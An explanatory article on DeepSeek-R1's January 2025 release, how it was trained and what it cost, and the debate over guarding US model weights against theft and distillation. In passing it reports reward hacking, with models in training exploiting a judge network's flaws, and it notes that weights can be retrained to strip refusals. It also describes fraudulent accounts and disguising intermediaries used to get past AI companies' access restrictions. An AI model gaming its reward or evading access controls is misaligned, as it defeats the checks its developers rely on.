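# DeepSeek-R1 and the debate over protecting US model weights

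## What did DeepSeek release in January 2025, and why did it matter for protecting model weights?

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model that DeepSeek, a Chinese company based in Hangzhou, released on 20 January 2025. On DeepSeek's own benchmarks, it came close to OpenAI's o1, one of the most capable American models at the time. Anyone could download R1 for free. Within eight days, US technology shares had fallen sharply and the White House had announced a national security review. The release also started a continuing argument about computer security. American AI companies guard the files that contain their best models, but it isn't obvious what this achieves if a rival can reach nearly the same capability without access to them.

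### Weights, outputs and access

A language model is, for practical purposes, a very large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights over weeks or months, on thousands of specialised chips, until the model produces useful text. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips to run them can use the model without limit or supervision. They can also train it further, including to remove its refusals. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) acknowledged this risk in DeepSeek's own technical paper, *DeepSeek-R1*, writing that further training by outsiders could compromise a public model's safety protections.

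An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and sells access, usually through an API (application programming interface). The customer's program sends text to the developer's computers and gets text back. The developer can log requests, refuse some of them, limit their number and close accounts. In a statement that VentureBeat quoted in December 2023, OpenAI said it provided access through an API to keep control of the weights and source code of its most capable models.

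Both R1 and o1 are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem in a long written sequence, called the chain of thought, before answering. Guo and colleagues printed a sample from R1's training data in which the task is to program a small dictionary. The sample covers the choice of a data structure, whether upper and lower case should count as different words, and a test of the example from the question, followed by the finished code. A developer can show users the full chain of thought, summarise it or hide it. According to *Reasoning Revealed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, DeepSeek already showed it in a preview of R1, whereas OpenAI did not display o1's reasoning steps. The choice matters because a written-out chain of thought is good training material for other models.

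A company that wants the capability of somebody else's closed model has roughly three ways to get it:

- It can train its own model independently, for which it needs data, chips and people who know how.
- It can use distillation, which means training its model on the outputs of the other one. For this it needs access to the outputs, and an ordinary API account may be enough.
- It can steal the weights, by breaking into the developer's systems, bribing an employee or some other means.

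Only theft yields the closed model itself, while distillation produces a new model with its own weights that imitates the original more or less well. (If the developer has already published the weights, anyone can simply download them.) People blur this distinction in public debate, and security researchers sometimes do too. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the think tank RAND, lists distillation among the ways to attack a model's weights, alongside break-ins and bribery.

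### From V3 to R1

In December 2024, a month before releasing R1, DeepSeek published DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight general-purpose model with 671 billion weights, about 37 billion of which are active for each token, or fragment of a word. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) claimed performance comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading closed American models. It put the cost of the official training run at $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments. People later associated this low figure with R1, but it was the cost of training V3.

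R1 followed on 20 January. DeepSeek built it on the V3 base model, mainly by rewarding correct answers to problems that a computer can check. DeepSeek (2025) described R1 as "on par with OpenAI-o1" in its release notice and put the code and weights under the MIT License, a very permissive software licence. It also expressly permitted others to train models on R1's outputs. DeepSeek had done this itself to make six smaller models, which it published with R1. It trained existing open-weight models from the Qwen and Llama families on text that R1 had helped to produce. Guo and colleagues report that this training set contained 800,000 samples.

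People who did not want to run a model this large themselves could use R1 through DeepSeek's API for $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for o1, about 27 times as much.

How good was it? The technical paper has a comparison with the December 2024 version of o1, from which these are some of the scores, in per cent:

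| Benchmark | What it tests | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | general knowledge, multiple choice | 90.8 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | doctoral-level science questions | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| SimpleQA | recall of obscure facts | 30.1 | 47.0 |
| DROP | reasoning over long texts | 92.2 | 90.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | competition programming | 65.9 | 63.4 |

According to *Chinese AI startup DeepSeek unveils open-source model to rival OpenAI o1* (2025), DeepSeek also reported that R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, "slightly surpassing" o1, and matched o1 on the MATH-500 problem set with 97.3%.

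"On par" is a fair summary for mathematics and competition programming, but it is generous for science questions and wrong for factual recall, where o1 was far ahead. The comparison also has weaknesses, which DeepSeek itself pointed out. Guo and colleagues took o1's scores from OpenAI's official reports instead of running the two models side by side, because they found OpenAI's API hard to reach from mainland China. They filtered test questions out of the training data by looking for matching strings of words, which misses paraphrases, so they said that benchmarks from before 2024 might be contaminated. They also acknowledged that R1 was not a huge improvement over V3 in software engineering, as opposed to programming contests.

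The DeepLearning.AI article covered run-time reasoning of the kind o1 does. In September 2024, outsiders could only pay for access to a model that reasoned this way. By late January 2025, they could download one, DeepSeek-R1.

 DeepSeek could not have recalled the file even if it had wanted to.

### The app, the market and the White House

Most people encountered DeepSeek through its chatbot app. It had been out in the United States since 10 January, and on 27 January it overtook ChatGPT as the top free app in Apple's US store, according to Reuters' *Chinese AI startup DeepSeek overtakes ChatGPT on Apple App Store* (2025). Reuters described the app as running on V3. R1 was available through an option called "DeepThink".

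On the same Monday, shares in Nvidia, the American company whose chips most AI developers use, fell by about 17%. Channels TV's *Nvidia Loses Nearly $600bn In Value As Chinese AI Firm Jolts Shares* (2025) put the loss in market value at $589 billion, and Daily Sabah's *Global selloff sheds $600B off Nvidia's value as DeepSeek jolts AI sector* put it at $593 billion. It was the largest one-day loss by any US company up to then. Dell, Oracle and Super Micro Computer, which sell or run data-centre equipment, each lost at least 8.7%, NBC DFW reported. The Nasdaq index fell by more than 3% while the Dow Jones closed higher, so the selloff was fairly specific to technology. Investors were worried about cheap competition and the high valuations of American AI companies. Their reaction is evidence of what they expected chips and AI services to earn, but it shows hardly anything about whether model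 weights are worth stealing.

President Donald Trump, speaking to House Republicans that day, called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry. He also thought a faster and cheaper way of building AI could be a net positive for the United States (Nolan, 2025). On Tuesday his press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said the National Security Council was "looking into" the security implications (Axios, *White House "looking into" national security implications of DeepSeek's AI*, 2025). The US Navy told its members not to use DeepSeek "in any capacity" (TechNode, 2025).

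David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made the accusation of theft. When a Fox News interviewer asked him whether DeepSeek's rise had involved the theft of intellectual property, he answered, "It's possible," and went on to talk about distillation (The News International, *US evaluates effect of China AI app DeepSeek on national security*). He also made the more definite claim that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had relied on the output of OpenAI's models (Li, 2025, *US Examines National Security Impacts of DeepSeek*).

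Sacks was talking about a model's outputs. In these remarks, neither he nor Leavitt nor Trump alleged that DeepSeek had obtained an American model's weights. Even if Sacks was right on every point, the failure was in controlling what customers do with a model's answers, and perfect security for the weights would not have prevented it.

### The case for guarding weights before R1

Security specialists had nonetheless been asking for tight protection of model weights. RAND's May 2024 report is the fullest statement of their case, and its terms recur in much of the later debate. For the report, Sella Nevo and five colleagues interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and the US government.

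Their argument rests on the fact that training a frontier model (one at the level of the most capable models of its time) costs far more than running it. Training takes enormous computing power, large amounts of data and unpublished techniques. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model costs an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens. A thief with the weights avoids the cost of training. He still needs chips to run the model and a description of its architecture, the structure the weights fit into, but RAND thought he might infer the architecture from the weights.

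There was also a practical reason to focus on weights: they were the part of a model most valuable to a thief and among the easiest for a developer to protect. Weights run to terabytes, which makes them slow to copy and easier to monitor, and most staff can do their work without being able to read the whole file. An architecture, by contrast, is simple enough for an engineer to memorize, and many employees need to know it, while training data often come from the public web.

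RAND listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from exploiting unpatched software to extortion and armed break-ins. It also defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5), based on which attackers a developer could expect to stop.

| Level | Attackers it should thwart | Examples of what RAND asks for |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | amateurs | multifactor authentication, basic staff training |
| SL2 | professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | weights on servers only, outside security reviews |
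| SL3 | criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disloyal employees | access through copy-resistant software, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | most routine operations by leading state hackers | hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | most top-priority operations by the most capable states | weights on a completely isolated network except in production use, eight independent layers |

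RAND wrote that achieving SL5, the top level, was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community, and that some of the measures would take years to develop. The experts agreed closely on SL1 and SL2 but much less on the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a determined great power. RAND offered the levels as a way to measure security and left open which models need which level. The levels are still used this way. The first revision of an *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a 2026 proposal for AI data centres, takes its central term from the report.

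Much of RAND's case for protecting weights was about the future. Nevo told VentureBeat in December 2023, after RAND had published an interim version of the report, that he was most concerned about what was coming, and that models might plausibly matter a great deal to national security within two years. RAND wrote that there is no value in securing particular copies of a model once its developer has published it, which is true of R1. But RAND did not consider what happens to the value of a closed model's weights when somebody else publishes a model almost as good, and R1 made that question relevant.

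The argument for protecting weights assumes that a stolen model is cheap to run and that a rival without it would need a lot of time and money to catch up. R1 did not change the first point, but it cast doubt on the second. A thief gains only what stolen weights offer beyond the best model he could get another way. On one reading of R1, that gain is now so small, with near-equivalents free to download, that defending weights against foreign states is no longer worth the enormous cost. On the opposite reading, a rival this close behind, with the skill and chips to use a stolen model at once, is exactly the thief to worry about, and a narrow American lead needs more protection than a wide one.

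## How was R1 built, and for how much?

The value of stolen weights to a thief depends on how hard it is to build a similar model from scratch. DeepSeek has described how it built R1 in some detail in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, the R1 paper, and *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the peer-reviewed version that *Nature* published in September with a long supplement. Almost all of this information comes from the company itself. Outsiders can test the finished model and try the method, but they largely have to trust DeepSeek's figures for the cost of training.

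### The base model

Developers train a language model in two phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but follows instructions badly. Post-training then turns it into something people can use. R1 and the V3 chatbot have the same base model and differ only in their post-training.

DeepSeek pre-trained that base model on 14.8 trillion tokens, mostly Chinese and English. According to the *Nature* paper, the text came from web pages and e-books and contained a lot of mathematics and code, so the model had already met plenty of written-out reasoning before anybody trained it to reason. (Some of the web pages also contained answers from OpenAI's models, which matters for the dispute over distillation.)

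V3's design keeps the computation per token low. It is a mixture-of-experts model, made up largely of many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them, so only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights are active for each token. Distributing tokens evenly among the experts is difficult. Developers usually add a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead added a bias term to each expert's score in the router, lowering it slightly when the expert had received too many tokens and raising it slightly when the expert had received too few.

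DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic in an eight-bit number format and compressed the running record of the text that a model keeps in memory while it writes. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, say the compression cut the memory needed for this record by about 93.3%. They considered it a real innovation that caught the attention of many American labs. They were less impressed by the eight-bit arithmetic, which leading American labs had been using for some time.

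### R1-Zero: reinforcement learning without worked solutions

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers, such as worked solutions written by people. DeepSeek skipped this step for R1-Zero, R1's experimental predecessor. Its researchers suspected that human solutions would limit the model, since people tend not to write down how they checked and reconsidered their work. They went straight to reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a program scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

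For this, DeepSeek needed problems whose answers a program can check. The collection in the *Nature* paper has 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 programming-contest problems, 8,000 bugs from real software projects, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. DeepSeek excluded mathematical proofs because they are hard to check.

The model received a reward of 1 for a correct final answer to a maths problem and 0 for a wrong one. A set of tests determined the reward for programs. The model received a further reward for putting its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. The quality of the reasoning did not affect the reward.

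Before R1, developers had mostly used reinforcement learning to make chatbots helpful and less toxic, by rewarding text that matched people's preferences. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* pointed out that preferences are subjective, whereas the answer to a maths problem can be checked. DeepSeek did not use a second neural network to judge the reasoning because it had observed that a model in training learns to exploit such a judge's flaws, which researchers call reward hacking.

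### How GRPO turns scores into training

DeepSeek adjusted the model's weights using group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm its researchers had introduced in 2024. "Policy" here means the model being trained.

A reward of 1 is not very informative by itself, because getting an easy problem right is no achievement. GRPO therefore compares several answers to the same question. The model writes a group of *G* answers, the program gives each a reward *r*, and each answer then gets an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

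$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two of them are correct. Counting only the accuracy reward, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct answer gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58. Training then makes the two correct answers more likely and the six wrong ones less likely.

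If only one of the eight answers were correct, its advantage would be about +2.65, so a rare success counts for more. If all eight were correct, or all eight wrong, every reward would equal the mean and the algorithm could learn nothing from the comparison. The questions therefore have to be ones the model gets right sometimes but not always.

The full objective, which training tries to make as large as possible, is:

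$$\mathcal{J} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{KL}\Big)\right]$$

Here *ρ* is the probability that the updated model assigns to an answer, divided by the probability that the model assigned to it when generating it. The "clip" term removes the incentive to change that probability too far at once. The last term penalizes drifting from a reference copy of the model. DeepSeek set the penalty's weight, *β*, to just 0.001 and replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the model could end up very far from where it started.

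The standard alternative, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), needs a second network that predicts how well a half-written answer will turn out. That network is usually about as large as the model itself, and the prediction is difficult when the model may revise its approach halfway through. DeepSeek compared the two algorithms on mathematics problems, using a model with 16 billion weights. With a common default setting, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO, but it came close after careful tuning. GRPO's main advantage is that it needs less memory and less tuning. DeepSeek's comparison gives little reason to think that it produces better reasoning than a well-tuned PPO.

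### What happened during training

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero was trained on 32 questions per step, with 16 answers generated for each question, or roughly 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and reached 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of several answers. The average human competitor scores 37.8%, according to the *Nature* paper.

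The answers also became much longer. DeepSeek counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" and found five to seven times as many as at the start of training. In one answer, the model interrupts its algebra with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and starts the problem again. No one had shown the model in post-training how to check its work, but doing so made a correct final answer more likely, so training reinforced it.

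DeepSeek calls this "self-evolution", which slightly overstates what happened. The base model's training data already included a great deal of human reasoning, and reinforcement learning could pick out and amplify habits the model already had. DeepSeek's engineers also intervened at step 8,200 by doubling the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both scores and answer lengths jumped. The word "wait" was nearly absent early on and became frequent only after about step 8,000.

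Still, the evidence supports the central finding that a base model of this quality can become a strong reasoner without anyone writing out solutions for it to copy. In *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (Gibney, 2025), one researcher says there is now "fairly clear" evidence that pure reinforcement learning can produce very high performance.

### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was not much of a product. It mixed Chinese and English within one chain of thought, its reasoning was hard to read, and it was poor at writing and at following instructions. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to the V3 base model and trained it in four stages:

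1. **Example data.** DeepSeek had R1-Zero answer thousands of problems and kept the answers that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a natural, conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same manner, and people checked the results. DeepSeek then fine-tuned the base model on these examples.
2. **Reinforcement learning.** This worked as it had for R1-Zero, with an added reward for the share of words in the right language. The language reward slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek accepted this for the sake of readability.
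3. **Filtered fine-tuning.** The model from the second stage wrote several answers to each of a large set of problems, and DeepSeek kept only the correct ones, about 600,000 in all. It added about 200,000 samples on other subjects, such as writing and translation, many of them from V3's own training data. It fine-tuned the base model on the combined set.
4. **A final round of reinforcement learning.** This combined the checkable problems with general requests, for which two neural networks judged whether the answers were helpful and harmless.

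In the fourth stage, DeepSeek used the judges' preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps. It had seen the risk of using them for longer in one experiment, where the helpfulness judge's score kept rising while the model's results on programming-contest problems got worse.

DeepSeek tested the model after each stage. These are some of the scores from *DeepSeek-R1*, in per cent:

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 | R1 |
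|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot (practical coding) | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (preferred answers) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

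R1-Zero already had the mathematical ability. After the stage with human-edited examples, the model did much worse at maths than R1-Zero, and it returned to R1-Zero's level on AIME only after stage 3. R1 never matched R1-Zero on the science questions, and on a Chinese mathematics olympiad it scored 78.8% against R1-Zero's 88.1%. The extra stages mainly gave DeepSeek a model that people would want to use, and they also improved its programming.

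These scores come from DeepSeek, and some of the tests may have leaked into the training data. However, a result in the *Nature* paper makes it hard to attribute the scores entirely to leakage. R1 solved 75% of the problems on AIME 2025, which came out after DeepSeek had trained the model, compared with 80% for o1. That is slightly below R1's score for 2024, but a model that had simply memorised the answers would probably have done much worse on the new questions.

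### The small distilled models

DeepSeek also used the 800,000 samples from the third stage, and no reinforcement learning, to train the six smaller models that it published with R1. The samples average about 5,400 tokens each, or roughly 4.3 billion tokens in total. That is about 0.03% of the amount of text used to pre-train V3.

The effect on mathematics was large. The smallest model, which has 1.5 billion weights and is small enough to run on a laptop, scored 28.9% on AIME 2024. GPT-4o scored 9.3% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 16.0%, though neither is a reasoning model. The 7-billion-weight version scored 55.5% and the 32-billion-weight version 72.6%. Other abilities carried over less reliably. On the science questions, the smallest model scored 33.8%, far below GPT-4o's 49.9%. In competition programming, it solved 16.9% of the LiveCodeBench problems against GPT-4o's 32.9%, but earned a higher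 rating on problems from the contest site Codeforces (954 against 759).

Could a small model get there by itself, without a teacher? DeepSeek tried this with the 32-billion-weight Qwen model. It trained one copy by reinforcement learning alone, with the same group size and number of questions per step as for R1-Zero, and another copy on R1's outputs. For comparison, it also listed QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model of the same size from Qwen's own developers. The scores are again in per cent:

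| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning alone | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.0 | 90.6 | 54.5 | 41.9 |
| Qwen 32B, trained on R1's outputs | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

The copy of the small model that learned from R1 scored higher on every test than the copy trained with reinforcement learning, by more than 25 percentage points on AIME. Reinforcement learning brought the small model to only 47.0% on AIME, while the same kind of training brought the 671-billion-weight base model to 77.9%. A small model seems able to imitate reasoning that it would be unlikely to develop on its own.

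DeepSeek ran this comparison at only one model size, and it did not try adding reinforcement learning after distillation, which it expected would raise the scores substantially. Still, it is fairly clear that someone first has to train a large model with reinforcement learning, and that a set of its written answers is then enough to pass on much of its skill at mathematics and programming to smaller models.

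### The $5.6 million and the $294,000

DeepSeek has published two sets of training costs. One is in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. The other covers the step from the V3 base model to R1, and DeepSeek left it out of the original R1 paper and published it only with the *Nature* paper. Both are counted in GPU-hours (one graphics processor working for one hour) on Nvidia's H800, a version of the company's H100 chip made to comply with US export rules. According to Patel and colleagues, the H800 has the same computing power as the H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly.

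| Item | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **R1 total** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

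The GPU hours DeepSeek reported for pre-training V3 would take 54 days on the 2,048 chips it used, which is consistent with its statement that pre-training took less than two months. R1-Zero trained on 512 chips for about 198 hours, and R1 trained on the same number for about 80 hours.

The dollar figures are what the hours would have cost if DeepSeek had rented the chips at $2 an hour, a price it assumed. Patel and colleagues report that DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres, so neither figure is a sum the company actually paid.

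These cost figures also leave out most of what it takes to develop a model. They omit staff, hardware purchases, and the earlier research that DeepSeek itself excluded from the V3 figure. The R1 figure omits DeepSeek's first experiments with the method, which used older A100 chips and a model with about 30 billion weights. It also omits failed attempts and the cost of the annotators who rewrote and checked the example data.

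The costs of V3 and R1 are also hard to separate, because DeepSeek used each project's models to develop the other. It taught the V3 chatbot to reason better by training it on outputs from an early model of the R1 series. The 5,000 GPU-hours for V3's post-training cannot include the training of that early model, since R1-Zero alone took 101,000. DeepSeek then used V3 to help write and judge the data for R1.

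The most misleading use of these numbers is to compare $5.6 million, or worse $294,000, with the total budget of an American AI company. Patel and colleagues likened this to treating the cost of one part as the cost of the whole product. As a like-for-like figure, they wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost tens of millions of dollars to train, and that Anthropic would hardly need to raise billions if that were its only expense.

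### Was V3 surprisingly cheap?

Even in a fair comparison, V3 took little computing. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours with 30.84 million for Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta that performed about as well or worse. Llama took about 11 times as many GPU-hours, even though Meta trained it on better chips. The mixture-of-experts design probably accounts for most of the difference, since Llama uses all of its 405 billion weights for every token, about 11 times as many as the 37 billion V3 uses.

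Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* describes the share of the chips' theoretical capacity that V3's training used as unspectacular. Epoch AI considers the run surprisingly expensive and attributes this to the experts being spread across many chips, which meant that almost every token had to travel between chips on its way into and out of each expert layer.

Costs were also falling everywhere. Patel and colleagues cited estimates that the computing needed for a given capability shrinks to a quarter every year, and noted that Anthropic's chief executive thought progress might be faster still. GPT-4o, the model most often compared with V3, was seven months old when V3 came out. Patel and colleagues credited DeepSeek with being the first to reach this combination of price and capability, but did not think it had broken the trend.

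They had a similar explanation for how R1 caught up with o1 within months. Reinforcement learning for reasoning was a new technique, and modest amounts of computing bring large gains early on. They expected the gaps to widen again as companies worked out how to spend more on it. They also thought DeepSeek was selling access to its models at cost to win market share. If so, its low API prices are poor evidence of what the models cost to develop.

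### What DeepSeek spent in total

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that used AI for trading and bought 10,000 A100 chips in 2021, before any export restrictions. High-Flyer set up DeepSeek as a separate company in May 2023 and funded it with its own money.

Patel and colleagues estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips. These included about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, and many more H20s, another version for the Chinese market, were on order. They put total investment in servers at about $1.6 billion and operating costs at $944 million, and they were confident that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware over its history. DeepSeek had about 150 employees at the time and allegedly offered promising candidates more than $1.3 million.

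These numbers are also somewhat uncertain. Patel and colleagues present the chip count as their belief, and DeepSeek shares the chips with High-Flyer, which also uses them for trading. Different versions of the estimate have also appeared. Deccan Herald's *How much did it cost to train DeepSeek* reported SemiAnalysis's figure for the servers as $1.3 billion.

At least one of the firm's guesses now looks wrong. Patel and colleagues supposed that DeepSeek had not disclosed the computing used for R1 because the number would have revealed that it had more chips than its public image suggested. In September, DeepSeek reported using 512 chips for less than two weeks. That figure may be too low, and it does not cover the experiments, but a company would have no need to hide it.

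The estimates and DeepSeek's own figures are compatible because they measure different things. The 2,048 chips that trained V3 are about 4% of 50,000. A company can own a billion dollars' worth of hardware and still use only a few million dollars' worth of computing for one successful run. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that money had never been the problem, but bans on shipments of advanced chips were.

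The smaller cost, of turning V3 into R1, may matter more to a rival who wants to follow DeepSeek. The V3 base model is free to download, so a rival could repeat that step with perhaps a few hundred thousand dollars' worth of chip time, plus the data and expertise. The same would presumably be true of a stolen base model.

### How far outsiders have reproduced it

Other groups began to test the recipe almost at once. *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) lists several of the early projects. The most ambitious was Open-R1, from the American company Hugging Face, which set out to rebuild the whole process in public, starting with the distilled models, then R1-Zero, then the full sequence of stages. It published its code and a data set of mathematical reasoning called OpenR1-Math-220k. Teams at the Hong Kong University of Science and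 Technology and the University of California, Berkeley, tried R1-Zero's method on small models, and the Berkeley team explicitly aimed to keep costs low. A Chinese community called Datawhale turned the method into a tutorial.

*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) reports that several groups had reproduced R1-Zero-style training by May 2025, though on a smaller scale and only for mathematics and programming. These reproductions are important evidence that the basic method works, because they don't depend on DeepSeek's word. If DeepSeek had left something essential out of the published method, these attempts should have failed.

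However, they did not produce another R1. The best open replication of R1-Zero in the list from spring 2025 had around 7 billion weights and scored 43.3% on AIME 2024. DeepSeek's distilled model of about the same size scored 55.5%, and R1-Zero itself scored 77.9%. Some of the gap with R1-Zero is due to size. But DeepSeek's description also left substantial details to work out. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of the replications, concluded that the best design for the algorithm and the rewards remained underexplored.

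The method is harder to apply to subjects without checkable answers. DeepSeek acknowledged that it had no reliable automatic reward for tasks such as writing, and that it used human-annotated examples and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning for them. Gibney reported that by September 2025 other researchers were trying to extend the method beyond mathematics and code, and were also using it to improve the reasoning of existing models.

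## Did DeepSeek train on the outputs of American models?

DeepSeek acknowledged in the *Nature* paper that the web pages it used to train V3's base model contained answers from OpenAI's models. American companies and officials also accuse it of deliberately collecting outputs in bulk through accounts on American services, against the terms of use, and training its own models on them.

DeepSeek's accusers have claimed since January 2025 that it trained on the outputs of American models, often without saying clearly which DeepSeek model they mean. There is fairly good evidence that DeepSeek employees have harvested outputs from American models at some point. The public evidence that they did so for R1, as released in January 2025, is much weaker.

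Distillation now includes training a model on another model's grades as well as its answers. In her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), Helen Toner, who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board, describes a common form as prompting one model for text that can serve as another's training data. That text may also be a grade, in which case the American model acts as the judge in reinforcement learning, and the new model learns from the scores without seeing any answers the American model wrote.

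### The accusations of 2025

In 2024, security researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, noticed people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026). This was the earliest observation, and it is one of the few allegations that clearly concern the period before R1's release. After the release, OpenAI and Microsoft began investigating whether DeepSeek had obtained data without authorisation, Bloomberg reported in the Taipei Times. The think tank FDD went further, writing in *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026) that both companies had claimed R1 was partly trained on ChatGPT.

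None of these accounts includes logs, a count of requests or a date more precise than the year. Heavy API traffic shows that somebody collected outputs, but not what they did with them. DeepSeek could have trained V3, R1 or a model it never released on them. It could also have used some of them for benchmarking, since AI companies routinely run their rivals' models on test questions.

David Sacks, the White House adviser, made his remark about "substantial evidence" within days of the release but did not say what the evidence was. *DeepSeek Unmasked*, an April 2025 report by the House Select Committee on China, concluded that it was "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation techniques.

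*China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026) presents this conclusion as a finding about R1 and says independent reporting has corroborated it. Mahmood, who works for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, was testifying to the same committee. The two articles he cites as corroboration are a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI was investigating and a Fortune report of what Sacks had said, so both are further reports of the same accusations. By the spring of 2025, a company, a White House adviser and a congressional committee had all reached the same conclusion, but as far as the public record shows, OpenAI and Microsoft held the underlying evidence.

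Mahmood is also inconsistent about the scale of the distillation. He writes that it was so substantial that V3 often identifies itself as ChatGPT, but a paragraph later he estimates that DeepSeek's researchers originally used "a few accounts" to create a few thousand samples. He cites DeepSeek's R1 paper for this estimate. The paper does describe a few thousand starting examples, but DeepSeek says these were answers from its own R1-Zero, edited by people and a language model. If this is the passage he means, it is not evidence that DeepSeek took anything from OpenAI.

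### OpenAI's memo and Anthropic's figures

On February 12, 2026, OpenAI sent the House committee a memo accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American companies. According to Seetharaman and Arámburo, who saw the memo for Reuters, OpenAI alleged that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions by using intermediaries that disguised where the requests came from. It also alleged that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs automatically. Mahmood adds that, according to OpenAI, attackers had begun using its models to filter training data and substitute for human feedback, as well as to write examples.

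These claims are about identifiable people and accounts, so they could be proven false and carry more weight than general suspicion. But they mostly concern later models. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of unfairly extracting results from US AI models*, Bloomberg says the memo is about training R1's next generation. OpenAI also has a commercial interest, since DeepSeek gives away a product that competes with the one OpenAI sells.

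Google reported an attack that month too, involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini models, according to Lawfare. Then, on 23 February, came the most detailed account by any company, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said that three Chinese companies had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Press reports often mention DeepSeek first, but it was responsible for very little of this:

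| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Share of the total | What it was after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | about 1% | reasoning, grading of answers, censorship-safe rewrites |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | about a fifth | use of software tools, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | nearly four fifths | coding, use and coordination of tools |

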